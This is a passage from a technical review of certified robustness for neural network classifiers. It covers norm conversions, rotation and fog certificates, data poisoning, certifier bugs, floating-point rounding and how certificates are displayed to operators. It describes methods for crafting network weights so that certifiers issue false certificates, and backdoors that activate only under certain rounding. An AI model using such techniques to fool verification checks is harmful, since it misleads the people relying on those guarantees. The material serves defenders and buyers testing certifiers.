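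Mangal and colleagues prove that a certificate rules out a change of class by any attacker known to stay within ε. Cullen and colleagues accept this, so they go too far when they conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information on which a user can act. Theorem 1 matters most when nobody can vouch that an attacker will stay within ε.

A missing certificate proves nothing about the input. The certifier may have been too loose or, as Mangal and colleagues warn, an attacker may have provoked the failure to make the system less useful. Caution is reasonable whatever the cause and requires no assumption about the attacker, so abstention is in practice a more dependable signal than a certificate.

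A certificate can also be statistical evidence that a prediction is correct. Mangal and colleagues cite an observation that classifiers trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust. Engineers can check whether this holds for their own system by comparing the accuracy of certified and uncertified predictions on labelled data. The result is an average over inputs like those tested, so it offers no protection against large, deliberate alterations.

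### How the guarantee depends on the norm

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Raising every value by one 8-bit step, 1/255, brightens the picture imperceptibly. This change has an ℓ2 size of √3072 / 255 = 0.217, which exceeds the certified radius of 36/255 = 0.141 that many papers report. The classifier may well handle the brighter image correctly, but a certificate at that radius does not prove it. The same certificate does cover a change of one step to any 1,295 values.

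The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms belong to a family, the ℓp norms, defined by ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. If an input has d values and a certified radius r_p in the ℓp norm, the radius that this guarantees in another norm, ℓq, is

r_q = r_p · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as 0. When q is smaller than p, the radius carries over unchanged, because the ℓp norm of a change never exceeds its ℓq norm. When q is larger, the worst case is a change spread evenly over all values. Its ℓp norm is d^(1/p − 1/q) times its ℓq norm, so the radius shrinks by that factor. Theorem 2 of Cullen and colleagues is the counterpart of this rule: beyond r_q, the certificate no longer excludes an attack.

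| Certificate for a CIFAR-10 image | Norm of the perturbation | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.141 | ℓ1 | 0.141 |
| ℓ2, 0.141 | ℓ∞ | 0.0025 (0.65 of a step) |
| ℓ∞, 0.031 (8 steps) | ℓ2 | 0.031 |

An ℓ∞ certificate with a radius of eight steps covers every image in which no value changes by more than eight steps, so it easily covers the brighter image. The ℓ2 guarantee it implies is very small, because changing a single value by nine steps already puts the image outside the certified region.

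Converting a certified radius from one norm to another is safe, but the result can be smaller than the exact radius. For the two-sensor classifier, the ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/√2, or 0.707, while the exact value is 0.714. The loss is small here because the classifier has only two inputs and their weights are similar. It can be much larger with thousands of inputs, so it is better to certify directly in the norm that fits the expected disturbance.

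### Rotation and camera movement

Rotating an image slightly can change many pixel values by large amounts, so the usual certificates, which limit changes in pixel values, rarely cover it. A certifier can limit the angle of rotation instead. The method in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) puts a layer that represents the rotation in front of the network, which lets CROWN certify a range of angles. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° in either direction, the method certified 98.0% of images, equal to the network's accuracy without rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 210.72 seconds for DeepG, an earlier program.

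Such a certificate covers rotations of the image given to the certifier. The argument for altered inputs fails if that image is already rotated, because rotating it back does not restore the original exactly. Fischer and colleagues get around this by computing a range for each pixel that covers every original the received image could have come from. They use these ranges to bound the error from rotating an image twice. A smoothed classifier then takes a vote over random rotations, with enough pixel noise added to account for that error, and the certified radius is an angle.

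In one test, an attack rotated images of digits by up to 10°. The smoothed classifier was right on 98% of the rotated images, and for 76% of these the method certified that the original has the same class. This took about 46 seconds per image.

Results for cameras are much weaker so far. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) examines a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to continue an approach. The certifier verified the classifier's predictions against camera shifts of 10 cm for only 16% of test images and against rotations of 1° for only 1%. The network was not trained for robustness, so these figures do not show what a network with such training could achieve.

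### Weather, blur and lighting

No simple formula describes fog, so *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator, a network trained on examples to add fog to a picture. A few control numbers determine how the fog looks. The certifier joins the generator to the classifier and proves that the predicted class stays the same for all control numbers within a radius δ. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images it certified within 20 minutes per image.

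| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The proof covers only the fog that the generator can produce. If real fog looks different, the certificate does not apply. The radius δ also has no physical unit, and its effect varies between images and generators, so an engineer cannot convert it directly into metres of visibility. When a proof fails, the certifier can return a counterexample, which a person can use to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

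### Sensor faults and unfamiliar inputs

A certificate covers a sensor fault only if the fault changes the input by a small amount. If one white pixel turns black, its three colour values change by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 change of 1.73, larger than most certified radii on photographs. Certificates designed for sensor faults seem to be rare. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of systems that combine software with physical machinery, found that published guarantees rarely include their sensing conditions, even when the guarantees depend heavily on measurement quality.

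A fault can even enlarge the radius. If the sensors of the two-sensor classifier report (100, 50), a hundred times their usual values, the margin is 500 and the certified radius is 100. The margin is this large because it grows steadily with distance from the boundary, even though the classifier has no training examples near these readings.

Unfamiliar inputs in general pose the same problem. A classifier must choose one of its classes even for an object that belongs to none of them, and that prediction can still get a valid certificate. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) notes that classifiers are more likely to mispredict unfamiliar inputs and mentions separate detectors that check for such inputs while the system runs. An attacker may also try to fool the detector, so the detector needs its own guarantees. Mangal and colleagues cite 2020 work by Bitterwolf,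 Meinke and Hein on detectors with certified robustness.

### Poisoned training data

A certificate takes the weights as given and proves only that the network's predictions are stable. It can therefore be valid even after a data poisoning attack, in which someone manipulates the training data. The resulting network may contain a backdoor that makes it predict a wrong class whenever a certain pattern appears in the input.

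Certificates against poisoning bound how much of the training data an attacker could change without changing a prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who may alter a small number of examples by any amount. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard training. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that computing the exact answer is NP-complete even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can change only labels, so they compute lower and upper bounds instead.

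### When the class ought to change

Certified accuracy is useful only if the correct answer stays the same within the radius ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε. Their proof assumes that clean inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true class is constant within ε of each clean input.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe a case where this assumption fails. They studied a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, which allows every pixel to change by up to 40% of the brightness range. They altered digits within that radius to look like other digits, 100 with a program and 50 by hand, and had 40 people label the results.

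The network kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but its labels matched the human labels for only 63% of them and for 12% of the images altered by hand. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed the wrong label. At a radius of 0.5, the assumption that the correct label stays the same within the radius would fail for every digit, because a uniformly grey image is within 0.5 of any image.

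A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), reports that the program mislabels some of its images. The agreement figures use human labels instead, so this does not affect them. The follow-up also found that training a network on invariance-based and ordinary adversarial examples at the same time makes it relatively robust to both.

On photographs, certified radii are usually too small for this problem to arise. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25 brightness steps can mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. Researchers have tested networks trained for formal verification at eight steps, about a third of that size.

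Small objects are an exception. Suppose a distant obstacle covers four pixels and differs from the road by 0.3 in each colour. Adding it to a picture of an empty road changes 12 values by 0.3, an ℓ2 distance of 1.04. If the empty picture is certified as "clear" with a radius of 1.1, the certificate proves that the classifier would miss the obstacle. A larger radius is therefore not always better. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself, so changing the distance measure is not an easy fix.

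The opposite error occurs when a certifier rejects a prediction over a class change that an expert would accept. For example, a sloppy digit may pass for either a 4 or a 9, so switching between the two is hardly a failure. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. They used an ensemble of other classifiers as the expert, which accepted a label if about 30% of its members chose it. The researchers then checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand.

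| Images | Counterexamples | Acceptable to the ensemble | Acceptable in the manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.03 | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the paper's counts, which do not match the 12.86% given in its text for digits. Most counterexamples were real errors by either measure. When the researchers let the digit network choose any label that the ensemble accepted for the original image, the number of certificates rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. Ambiguous images therefore explain few of the missing certificates, at least for this network.

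### Whether a partial guarantee is worth having

Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates are valuable despite these gaps. Within its radius, a certificate rules out new attacks as well as known ones, so defenders don't have to keep responding to each new attack. They regard robustness to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for critical uses and a basis for broader guarantees. The certificates for rotation and fog support the claim about broader guarantees, because they apply the same methods to angles and control numbers. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that few deployed systems use certified defenses and that the research's practical impact is unclear.

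Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection improves security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards. They give advice on how to present certificates and who should have access to them. Their worry is plausible, though they offer no measurements of how users respond.

The value of a certificate depends mainly on whether designers can justify the disturbance bound. They can measure a sensor's electrical noise and choose ε with a margin above it. A certificate at ε then proves that noise within that bound did not change the prediction. An attacker who can place objects in front of a camera has no comparable limit, so the warning from Cullen and colleagues is justified in that case. Current radii are often too small to cover even harmless disturbances, such as a slight change in brightness. Designers therefore have to compare the certified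 radius with disturbances measured on the actual sensor, and they need separate evidence that the classifier is accurate and that its inputs resemble its training data.

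## False certificates from software errors and rounding

The proof behind a certificate concerns an ideal network that computes with exact numbers and an ideal certifier that makes no mistakes. A deployed system runs both as software, which may contain bugs and which rounds most of the numbers it computes. Even if the proof on paper is correct, three kinds of error can lead to a false certificate:

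- **Bugs in the certifier.** The program does not do what the proof describes.
- **Rounding in the certifier.** The program follows the proof, but its arithmetic is slightly off and the radius comes out too large.
- **Rounding in the network.** The certificate is true of the exact network, but the deployed network computes slightly different scores.

Randomized smoothing has a known error probability, but none of these errors comes with a stated limit.

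### Bugs in the certifier

Tobler and colleagues found two bugs and a rounding problem in the program that Leino and colleagues had published for globally robust networks. The first bug made the program underestimate the Lipschitz constants of certain networks. To demonstrate it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and altered its weights to trigger the bug while leaving the true constants essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, almost as high as the network's ordinary accuracy of 98.45%. They found counterexamples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the predictions on the 10,000 test images were robust.

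The second bug, in the check on individual predictions, let an attacker who knew the weights craft inputs that received a certificate at any radius. In networks with extremely small weights, the rounding problem could turn the constants into zero, which would give every input a certificate at any radius.

Someone could exploit the first bug by publishing a network with a false claim of robustness, which this program would then confirm. Ordinary networks are much less affected. On three normally trained networks, the program's certified accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points higher than that of the verified certifier Tobler and colleagues wrote to replace it.

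Formal verification programs are more complex, and they have had bugs too. A false proof looks like a success until someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the program Marabou reported proofs for all instances in a set of vision transformers, but the organisers later found these results unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. This produced 206 instances with a known counterexample that strong attacks do not find, so any proof of robustness for one of these instances is false. α,β-CROWN, the competition's regular winner, issued false certificates for 10 of the 206, and the 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29.

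The α,β-CROWN errors came from a library that computes bounds. Its code for layers that average neighbouring values was written for one setting and returned wrong bounds for others. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, used the same library and issued the same 10 false certificates, so agreement between two programs is weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but the cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition included a set of such problems in 2025.

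A program can also correctly implement an unsound method. Power iteration, which can underestimate the spectral norm, is widely used to build networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, according to *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025).

### Rounding in the certifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits (about 7 decimal digits), and double precision keeps 53 (about 16 decimal digits). In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits.

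Rounding can push a certified radius above the true one. The two-sensor classifier had an exact ℓ∞ radius of 5/7, or 0.714285…. A certifier that rounds to four decimal places would report 0.7143. Lowering both readings by 0.71429 stays within the reported radius, but it reduces the margin to 5 − 7 × 0.71429 = −0.00003 and changes the class.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched systematically for such cases, using unmodified networks and inputs. Their attack succeeded in more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against a linear classifier of handwritten digits and up to 15% against a neural network. For these figures, they measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round the length down. When they required the true length to be within the radius, the attack still succeeded, but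 less often.

Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For the two-sensor classifier, this gives a range from 0.7142 to 0.7143, and the certifier reports the lower end. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a sound fix, because the error depends on the number of input values and operations. Jin and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed after they had subtracted 0.1.

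### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues removed both bugs and rounding from the certifier by writing it in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check proofs about the code. Their program has the usual two stages of a Lipschitz certifier, and they proved a property of each:

- The first stage returns valid margin Lipschitz constants for the network.
- If the second stage certifies a list of scores at ε, then no input within ε of any input that produces those scores has a different class.

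The proofs cover the code that actually runs, so they rule out all the flaws found in the earlier program. The certifier computes with exact fractions. It rounds up where it must approximate, as with square roots, and adds a bound on the error when it shortens long fractions.

The proofs rely on three standard mathematical facts that the researchers did not prove in Dafny: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of the spectral norm. A user must also trust Dafny and the compiler used to build the program. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

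Exact fractions make the first stage slow. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for a network that classifies digits, 20 minutes for one that classifies pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

Tobler and colleagues note that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. This is feasible for a Lipschitz certifier because the program is small, but it would be prohibitive for many of the more complex verifiers. Alternatively, a verifier can write out each proof for a much simpler program to check. Marabou can do this, but its original proof checker was unverified. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that has been proved correct.

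### Rounding in the network

The Dafny proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding in the deployed network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used this gap to produce false certificates from complete certifiers, whose radii leave no margin for error. Lipschitz certifiers usually report a radius smaller than the true one, and that margin might have been enough to cover the rounding error.

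Murray showed that it is not, using the verified certifier and the three networks from the Dafny study. He ran three searches for pairs of inputs that refute a certificate and rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic.

The first search was for any counterexample, starting from points very close to a decision boundary. It found 30 for each network, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

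For each certified test image, the second search looked for another image within the standard radius that the network classifies differently, the case that matters to users. It found none for the three networks, which had been trained normally. The search can miss counterexamples, so this result is reassuring but does not prove that the certificates hold.

For the third search, Murray acted as an attacker who controls the weights. He altered the networks so that very large values arise inside them and cancel out before the output. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the scores and leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged. In single precision, the large values cause rounding errors, much as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still certified about as many of their predictions as before.

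| Images | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds because the search is incomplete.

An attacker can also exploit the order of additions, which affects the result of a long floating-point sum and varies between machines and sometimes between runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with backdoors that become active only under a particular order or precision. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. More exact arithmetic in the certifier would not have helped, because the networks are harmless when computed exactly.

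### Adding rounding error to the required margin

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding can change a network's scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. The argument has three steps:

1. The system observes the margin that the deployed network computes at the input x. The exact margin may be lower by up to E₁.
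2. Moving from x to any point within ε lowers the exact margin by at most L · ε.
3. At that point, the deployed network's margin may be lower than the exact margin by up to E₂.

The prediction is therefore robust if, for every competing class,

margin > L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

In the earlier three-class example, "clear" had a margin of 1.2 over "blocked". The constant was 3 and ε was 0.3, so the exact check required a margin above 0.9. If E₁ is 0.05 and E₂ is 0.06, the required margin rises to 1.01 and "clear" still passes the check against "blocked". If an attacker's weights raise both terms to 0.2, the required margin is 1.3 and the certifier abstains.

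To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier tracks the gap between exact and rounded values through the network. Each layer can multiply the existing gap by slightly more than its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding error that grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the standard radii.

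The loss in certified accuracy is small for most networks but large for CIFAR-10, as the table below shows. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, and a CIFAR-10 image can be about 207 times as long as the radius to be certified, compared with a ratio of 35 for handwritten characters. Network size does not explain the difference, because a network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point on the handwritten characters.

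Before deployment, engineers can recover much of the lost certified accuracy by also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the single-precision values deviate. The certifier then uses these measurements in place of some of the worst-case limits. On CIFAR-10, this recovered more than half of the loss.

### Comparison with ERAN

Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier that computes linear bounds layer by layer. To his knowledge, ERAN is the only other public program shown to account for the network's rounding at this scale. The table gives certified accuracy on five datasets, the last two consisting of handwritten letters and digits.

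| Images | Murray, exact network | Murray, single precision | Murray, with measurements | ERAN, exact network | ERAN, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

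The last column comes from a version of ERAN that Murray modified in its favour. The modified version allows for less rounding than can occur, so it is not sound for single precision. In its original single-precision mode, ERAN certified 90.5% of the digits and almost nothing on the other four datasets. ERAN's task was also easier, because it uses the ℓ∞ norm and Murray gave it a region that fits inside his ℓ2 ball.

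ERAN loses so many certificates because it adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and the allowances build up across the width and depth of the network. Murray's method adds a single term to the final margin and is also faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop processor, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

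All the networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which gives Murray's certifier an advantage unrelated to rounding. This may explain some of the difference in the exact columns, but not why ERAN loses so much more when rounding is included.

In double precision, neither program lost any certificates to rounding. In half precision, neither could certify anything.

### Which parts rest on proofs

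Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs cover the rounding bounds, the check for excessively large values, the certification rule and the faster method for computing spectral norms. They assume standard properties of the spectral norm.

The certifier that produced the results is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof covers its code. Murray confirmed on three networks that the parts that do not deal with rounding give exactly the same results as the verified Dafny certifier, and he relied on careful auditing for the rest. He used AI tools to write both the proofs and the program, but Rocq checks only the proofs. A person still has to confirm that the theorems state the right thing.

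| | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | proved in Dafny | proved in Rocq |
| Certifier's code | proved in Dafny | unverified Python |
| Rounding in the certifier | avoided with exact fractions | exact fractions, plus double precision with an error bound |
| Rounding in the network | not covered | covered for standard arithmetic |
| Computing constants for CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |
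| Time per prediction | about 8 ms | 2 to 16 ms |

Neither certifier combines verified code with a guarantee for the rounded network. Murray's rounding bound holds for any order of additions, which covers one of the differences that Szász and colleagues exploited. It does not yet cover operations that some processors merge into one step, or specialised low-precision hardware. Murray extended the theory to software that replaces extremely small results with zero, but only on paper, not in Rocq.

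### What to ask for when buying a certifier

A buyer should find out which number format, processor and software the guarantee covers, and whether the certificate allows for the network's rounding. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and Marabou both assume exact arithmetic. Running the network in double precision makes the difference between its exact and computed outputs tiny, and a check like Murray's can then account for this difference without losing certificates.

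"Formally verified" can mean that only the mathematics has been verified, as with Murray's certifier, or that the code has been too, as with the Dafny program. The supplier should list what the proofs assume and which code they leave out.

Any unverified code still needs testing. The supplier should run the certifier on networks with hidden counterexamples. These networks should include every type of layer in the buyer's network, because the α,β-CROWN bug affected only one type. Zhou and colleagues have published a set of such test networks and a method for training more. The buyer can also attack the actual network's certified predictions. A single verified counterexample within the certified radius proves that the certificate is false.

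The protection needed depends on where the network comes from. The 8,682 false certificates and the refuted certificates at standard radii all required specially chosen weights. If the buyer trained the network from scratch in single or double precision, ordinary bugs are probably a greater risk than rounding. If the network comes from an untrusted source, the buyer should recompute the certified accuracy with a sound certifier and insist on a bound for rounding error. The answers apply only to the versions tested, so the supplier should repeat the tests whenever the certifier, the network's software or the hardware changes.

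## How certificates are shown to operators

A sound certificate helps an operator only if the operator draws the right conclusion from it, and almost nothing is known about how well people do this. Literature searches found no study in which people were shown robustness certificates while making decisions. The only evidence is indirect, from experiments with quality seals and displayed AI confidence.

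### Indirect evidence from user studies

The closest experiment tested a general claim of formal verification rather than a certificate for one prediction. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an online bank's advisor invest any part of it. Each person read about one of four randomly assigned advisors: a program with no information about its quality, a program with a certificate from an inspection agency, a program with a mathematical proof that it functions correctly, or a human with a certificate.

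| | No information | Certified | Formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived dependability (1–7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Felt understanding of the advisor (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Felt understanding was the only one of these measures that differed significantly between the three programs. The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified program than for the other two, but individual investments varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The rise in felt understanding should concern designers of certificate displays, because participants had learned very little about how the program chose investments.

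The participants were members of the public investing imaginary money, and the proof covered the program as a whole. Learning whether the investment had succeeded affected their trust much more than the proof did. Operators who use a classifier every day often learn whether it was right, so the wording of a certificate may matter less to them.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust. Participants most wanted verification seals, the kind they understood least. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports that labels can ease worries about data protection, but that worries about a model's performance are harder to address.

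A useful display leads people to accept more of the correct predictions and reject more of the wrong ones, rather than trust both more. Showing the AI's confidence does not reliably do this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people accepted recommendations more often when the AI showed high confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

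Another experiment, with about 200 participants, measured how confident people were in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports averages of about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work in which medical diagnoses were more accurate when AI assistance came with confidence scores, and other work in which explanations helped when they revealed where the AI might fail. How much any display matters also depends on how sure people already are. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the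 most confident.

If these results carry over to certificates, a missing certificate will improve decisions only when the operator can check the prediction another way, such as with a second sensor or a slower simulation, because otherwise the operator can only hesitate.

It would not be hard to test directly how showing certificates affects operators. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus et al. showed the AI's confidence to some participants and withheld it from others, and varied the AI's accuracy from well below human level upward. The same design would work with certificates, but some of the certified predictions would have to be wrong for the experiment to detect operators who mistake stability for correctness.

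### What each display lets an operator conclude

The two-sensor classifier from the first section predicts "clear" at the readings (1, 0.5), with a Euclidean radius of 1. The table shows five ways to display this result, assuming a disturbance bound of 0.4.

| Display | Example | Conclusion the operator can draw |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "clear", certified at 0.4 | a disturbance of up to 0.4 did not change the class |
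| Radius | 1 | no disturbance smaller than 1 changed the class |
| Region | a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0.5) | all readings inside the circle give "clear" |
| Nearest change of class | (0.4, −0.3) | the prediction is most sensitive to a joint fall in both readings |
| Certified confidence | at least 88% after any change up to 0.4 | the smoothed classifier's support for "clear" stays high |

A flag is the easiest display to read, but a negative flag can lead an operator to mistake a timeout for evidence that the prediction is fragile. Showing "counterexample found" and "no result" as separate states prevents this.

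A radius gives more information, but it is a lower bound, and an operator could easily mistake it for the distance at which the prediction fails. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two on a task with rotated digits. A search for attacks within 5 pixels succeeded on 82 of 100 images, at distances that averaged 3.4 times the certified radius, and found none for the other 18. Putting "at least" before the number avoids the misunderstanding. The display can also show the size of the smallest successful attack found, which is an upper bound on the distance at which the prediction fails.

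A certified region is easy to picture when a classifier has two inputs. With more inputs, a flat diagram can show only two at a time, and its meaning depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ region is a box, so a rectangle drawn for two inputs is correct as long as every other input stays within its own range. An ℓ2 region is a ball, so a full-sized circle is correct only if all the other inputs keep their current values, because any change in them uses up part of the radius. The caption therefore has to state how much the inputs not shown can change.

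A display can also show the nearest input that would change the predicted class, so the operator sees the direction of the change as well as its size. An operator who sees that a fall in both readings together would turn "clear" into "blocked" can check whether such a fall is plausible. Only an exact method is guaranteed to find the nearest such input, since an attack may miss a closer one.

### Certified confidence

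Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, compared certified radii with prediction scores for smoothed image classifiers and found very little correlation. Some images with low scores had large radii, so a large radius does not mean that the classifier is confident. Many ImageNet images also shared a radius of about 0.95, the maximum that the number of samples allowed, so an operator cannot use the radius to rank those predictions.

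Certified confidence addresses the first problem. It is a lower limit on the class's average score under noise, valid for every perturbation up to a stated size. Scores here run from 0 to 1. If the average score at the received input is p, then after any perturbation of length r it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is the expression from the smoothing proof, with an average score in place of a share of votes. The proof still applies because a score of 0.9 can be treated as a 90% chance of voting for the class. With σ = 0.5, the two-sensor classifier predicts "clear" for 97.7% of noisy copies. A perturbation of length 0.4 shifts the noisy copies by 0.8 standard deviations, so the share stays above Φ(2 − 0.8), or 88%.

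The average score alone can give a needlessly low limit. If a network scores the predicted class at 0.9 on every one of 100,000 noisy copies, the formula gives a limit of only 0.68 at r = 0.4, because a network that scores 1 on most copies and 0 on the rest could have the same average. Kumar and colleagues therefore use the distribution of the scores. Here, nearly all copies score at least 0.9, and the smoothing bound proves that nearly all would still do so after the perturbation, so the limit is about 0.90.

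Certified confidence limits how far a classifier's score can fall, but that score may not match the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is right only 70% of the time when its average score is 0.9, a certified score of 0.88 does not mean it is right 88% of the time. Engineers have to compare scores with actual accuracy on labelled data before operators can read them as probabilities.

### Certified regions for power-grid operators

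The most developed proposal for showing certificates to operators comes from electric power systems. A grid operator needs to know whether an operating point (a combination of generator outputs and loads) is secure, which roughly means that the grid would keep running if a component failed. Checking this with conventional simulations is slow. A neural network can classify thousands of operating points at once, but operators cannot tell how it would classify points between the ones engineers have tested.

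In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis addressed this with exact certification by mixed-integer programming. A magazine article for power engineers, in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022), describes the procedure, which has these steps:

1. **Choose a reference point.** This can be any operating point, for example one that a conventional simulation has shown to be secure.
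2. **Find the nearest change.** The solver looks for the closest operating point that the network classifies as "not secure".
3. **Draw the region.** The distance to that point determines a rectangle around the reference point, in which the network always predicts "secure".
4. **Repeat.** Many reference points produce a map of certified regions, some secure and some not.
5. **Check the boundary.** A conventional simulation shows whether the point from the second step really is insecure. If the network is wrong there, engineers add the point to the training data with the correct label and retrain.

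With each input i divided by its permitted range sᵢ, the second step can be written as

minimise maxᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| / sᵢ, subject to score of "not secure" ≥ score of "secure",

where x̂ is the reference point. As an illustration, suppose generator A can produce up to 200 MW and generator B up to 80 MW, and the solver returns a distance of 0.06. The rectangle then extends 12 MW to either side of generator A's current output and 4.8 MW to either side of generator B's.

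Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis demonstrated the method in simulations of standard test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet). They showed that exact regions can be computed for such classifiers and that the search can find mistakes random testing might miss. They did not test the diagrams with operators, so whether the diagrams lead to better decisions is still an open question.

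According to the magazine article, operators can begin to trust a network once they can anticipate how it will classify every point in a region. This is a reasonable claim about predictability, but the certificate covers only the network's classifications, so a region certified as "secure" can still contain operating points at which the grid would fail. The simulation in the fifth step checks only individual points, so it can reveal such an error but cannot show that the region has none.

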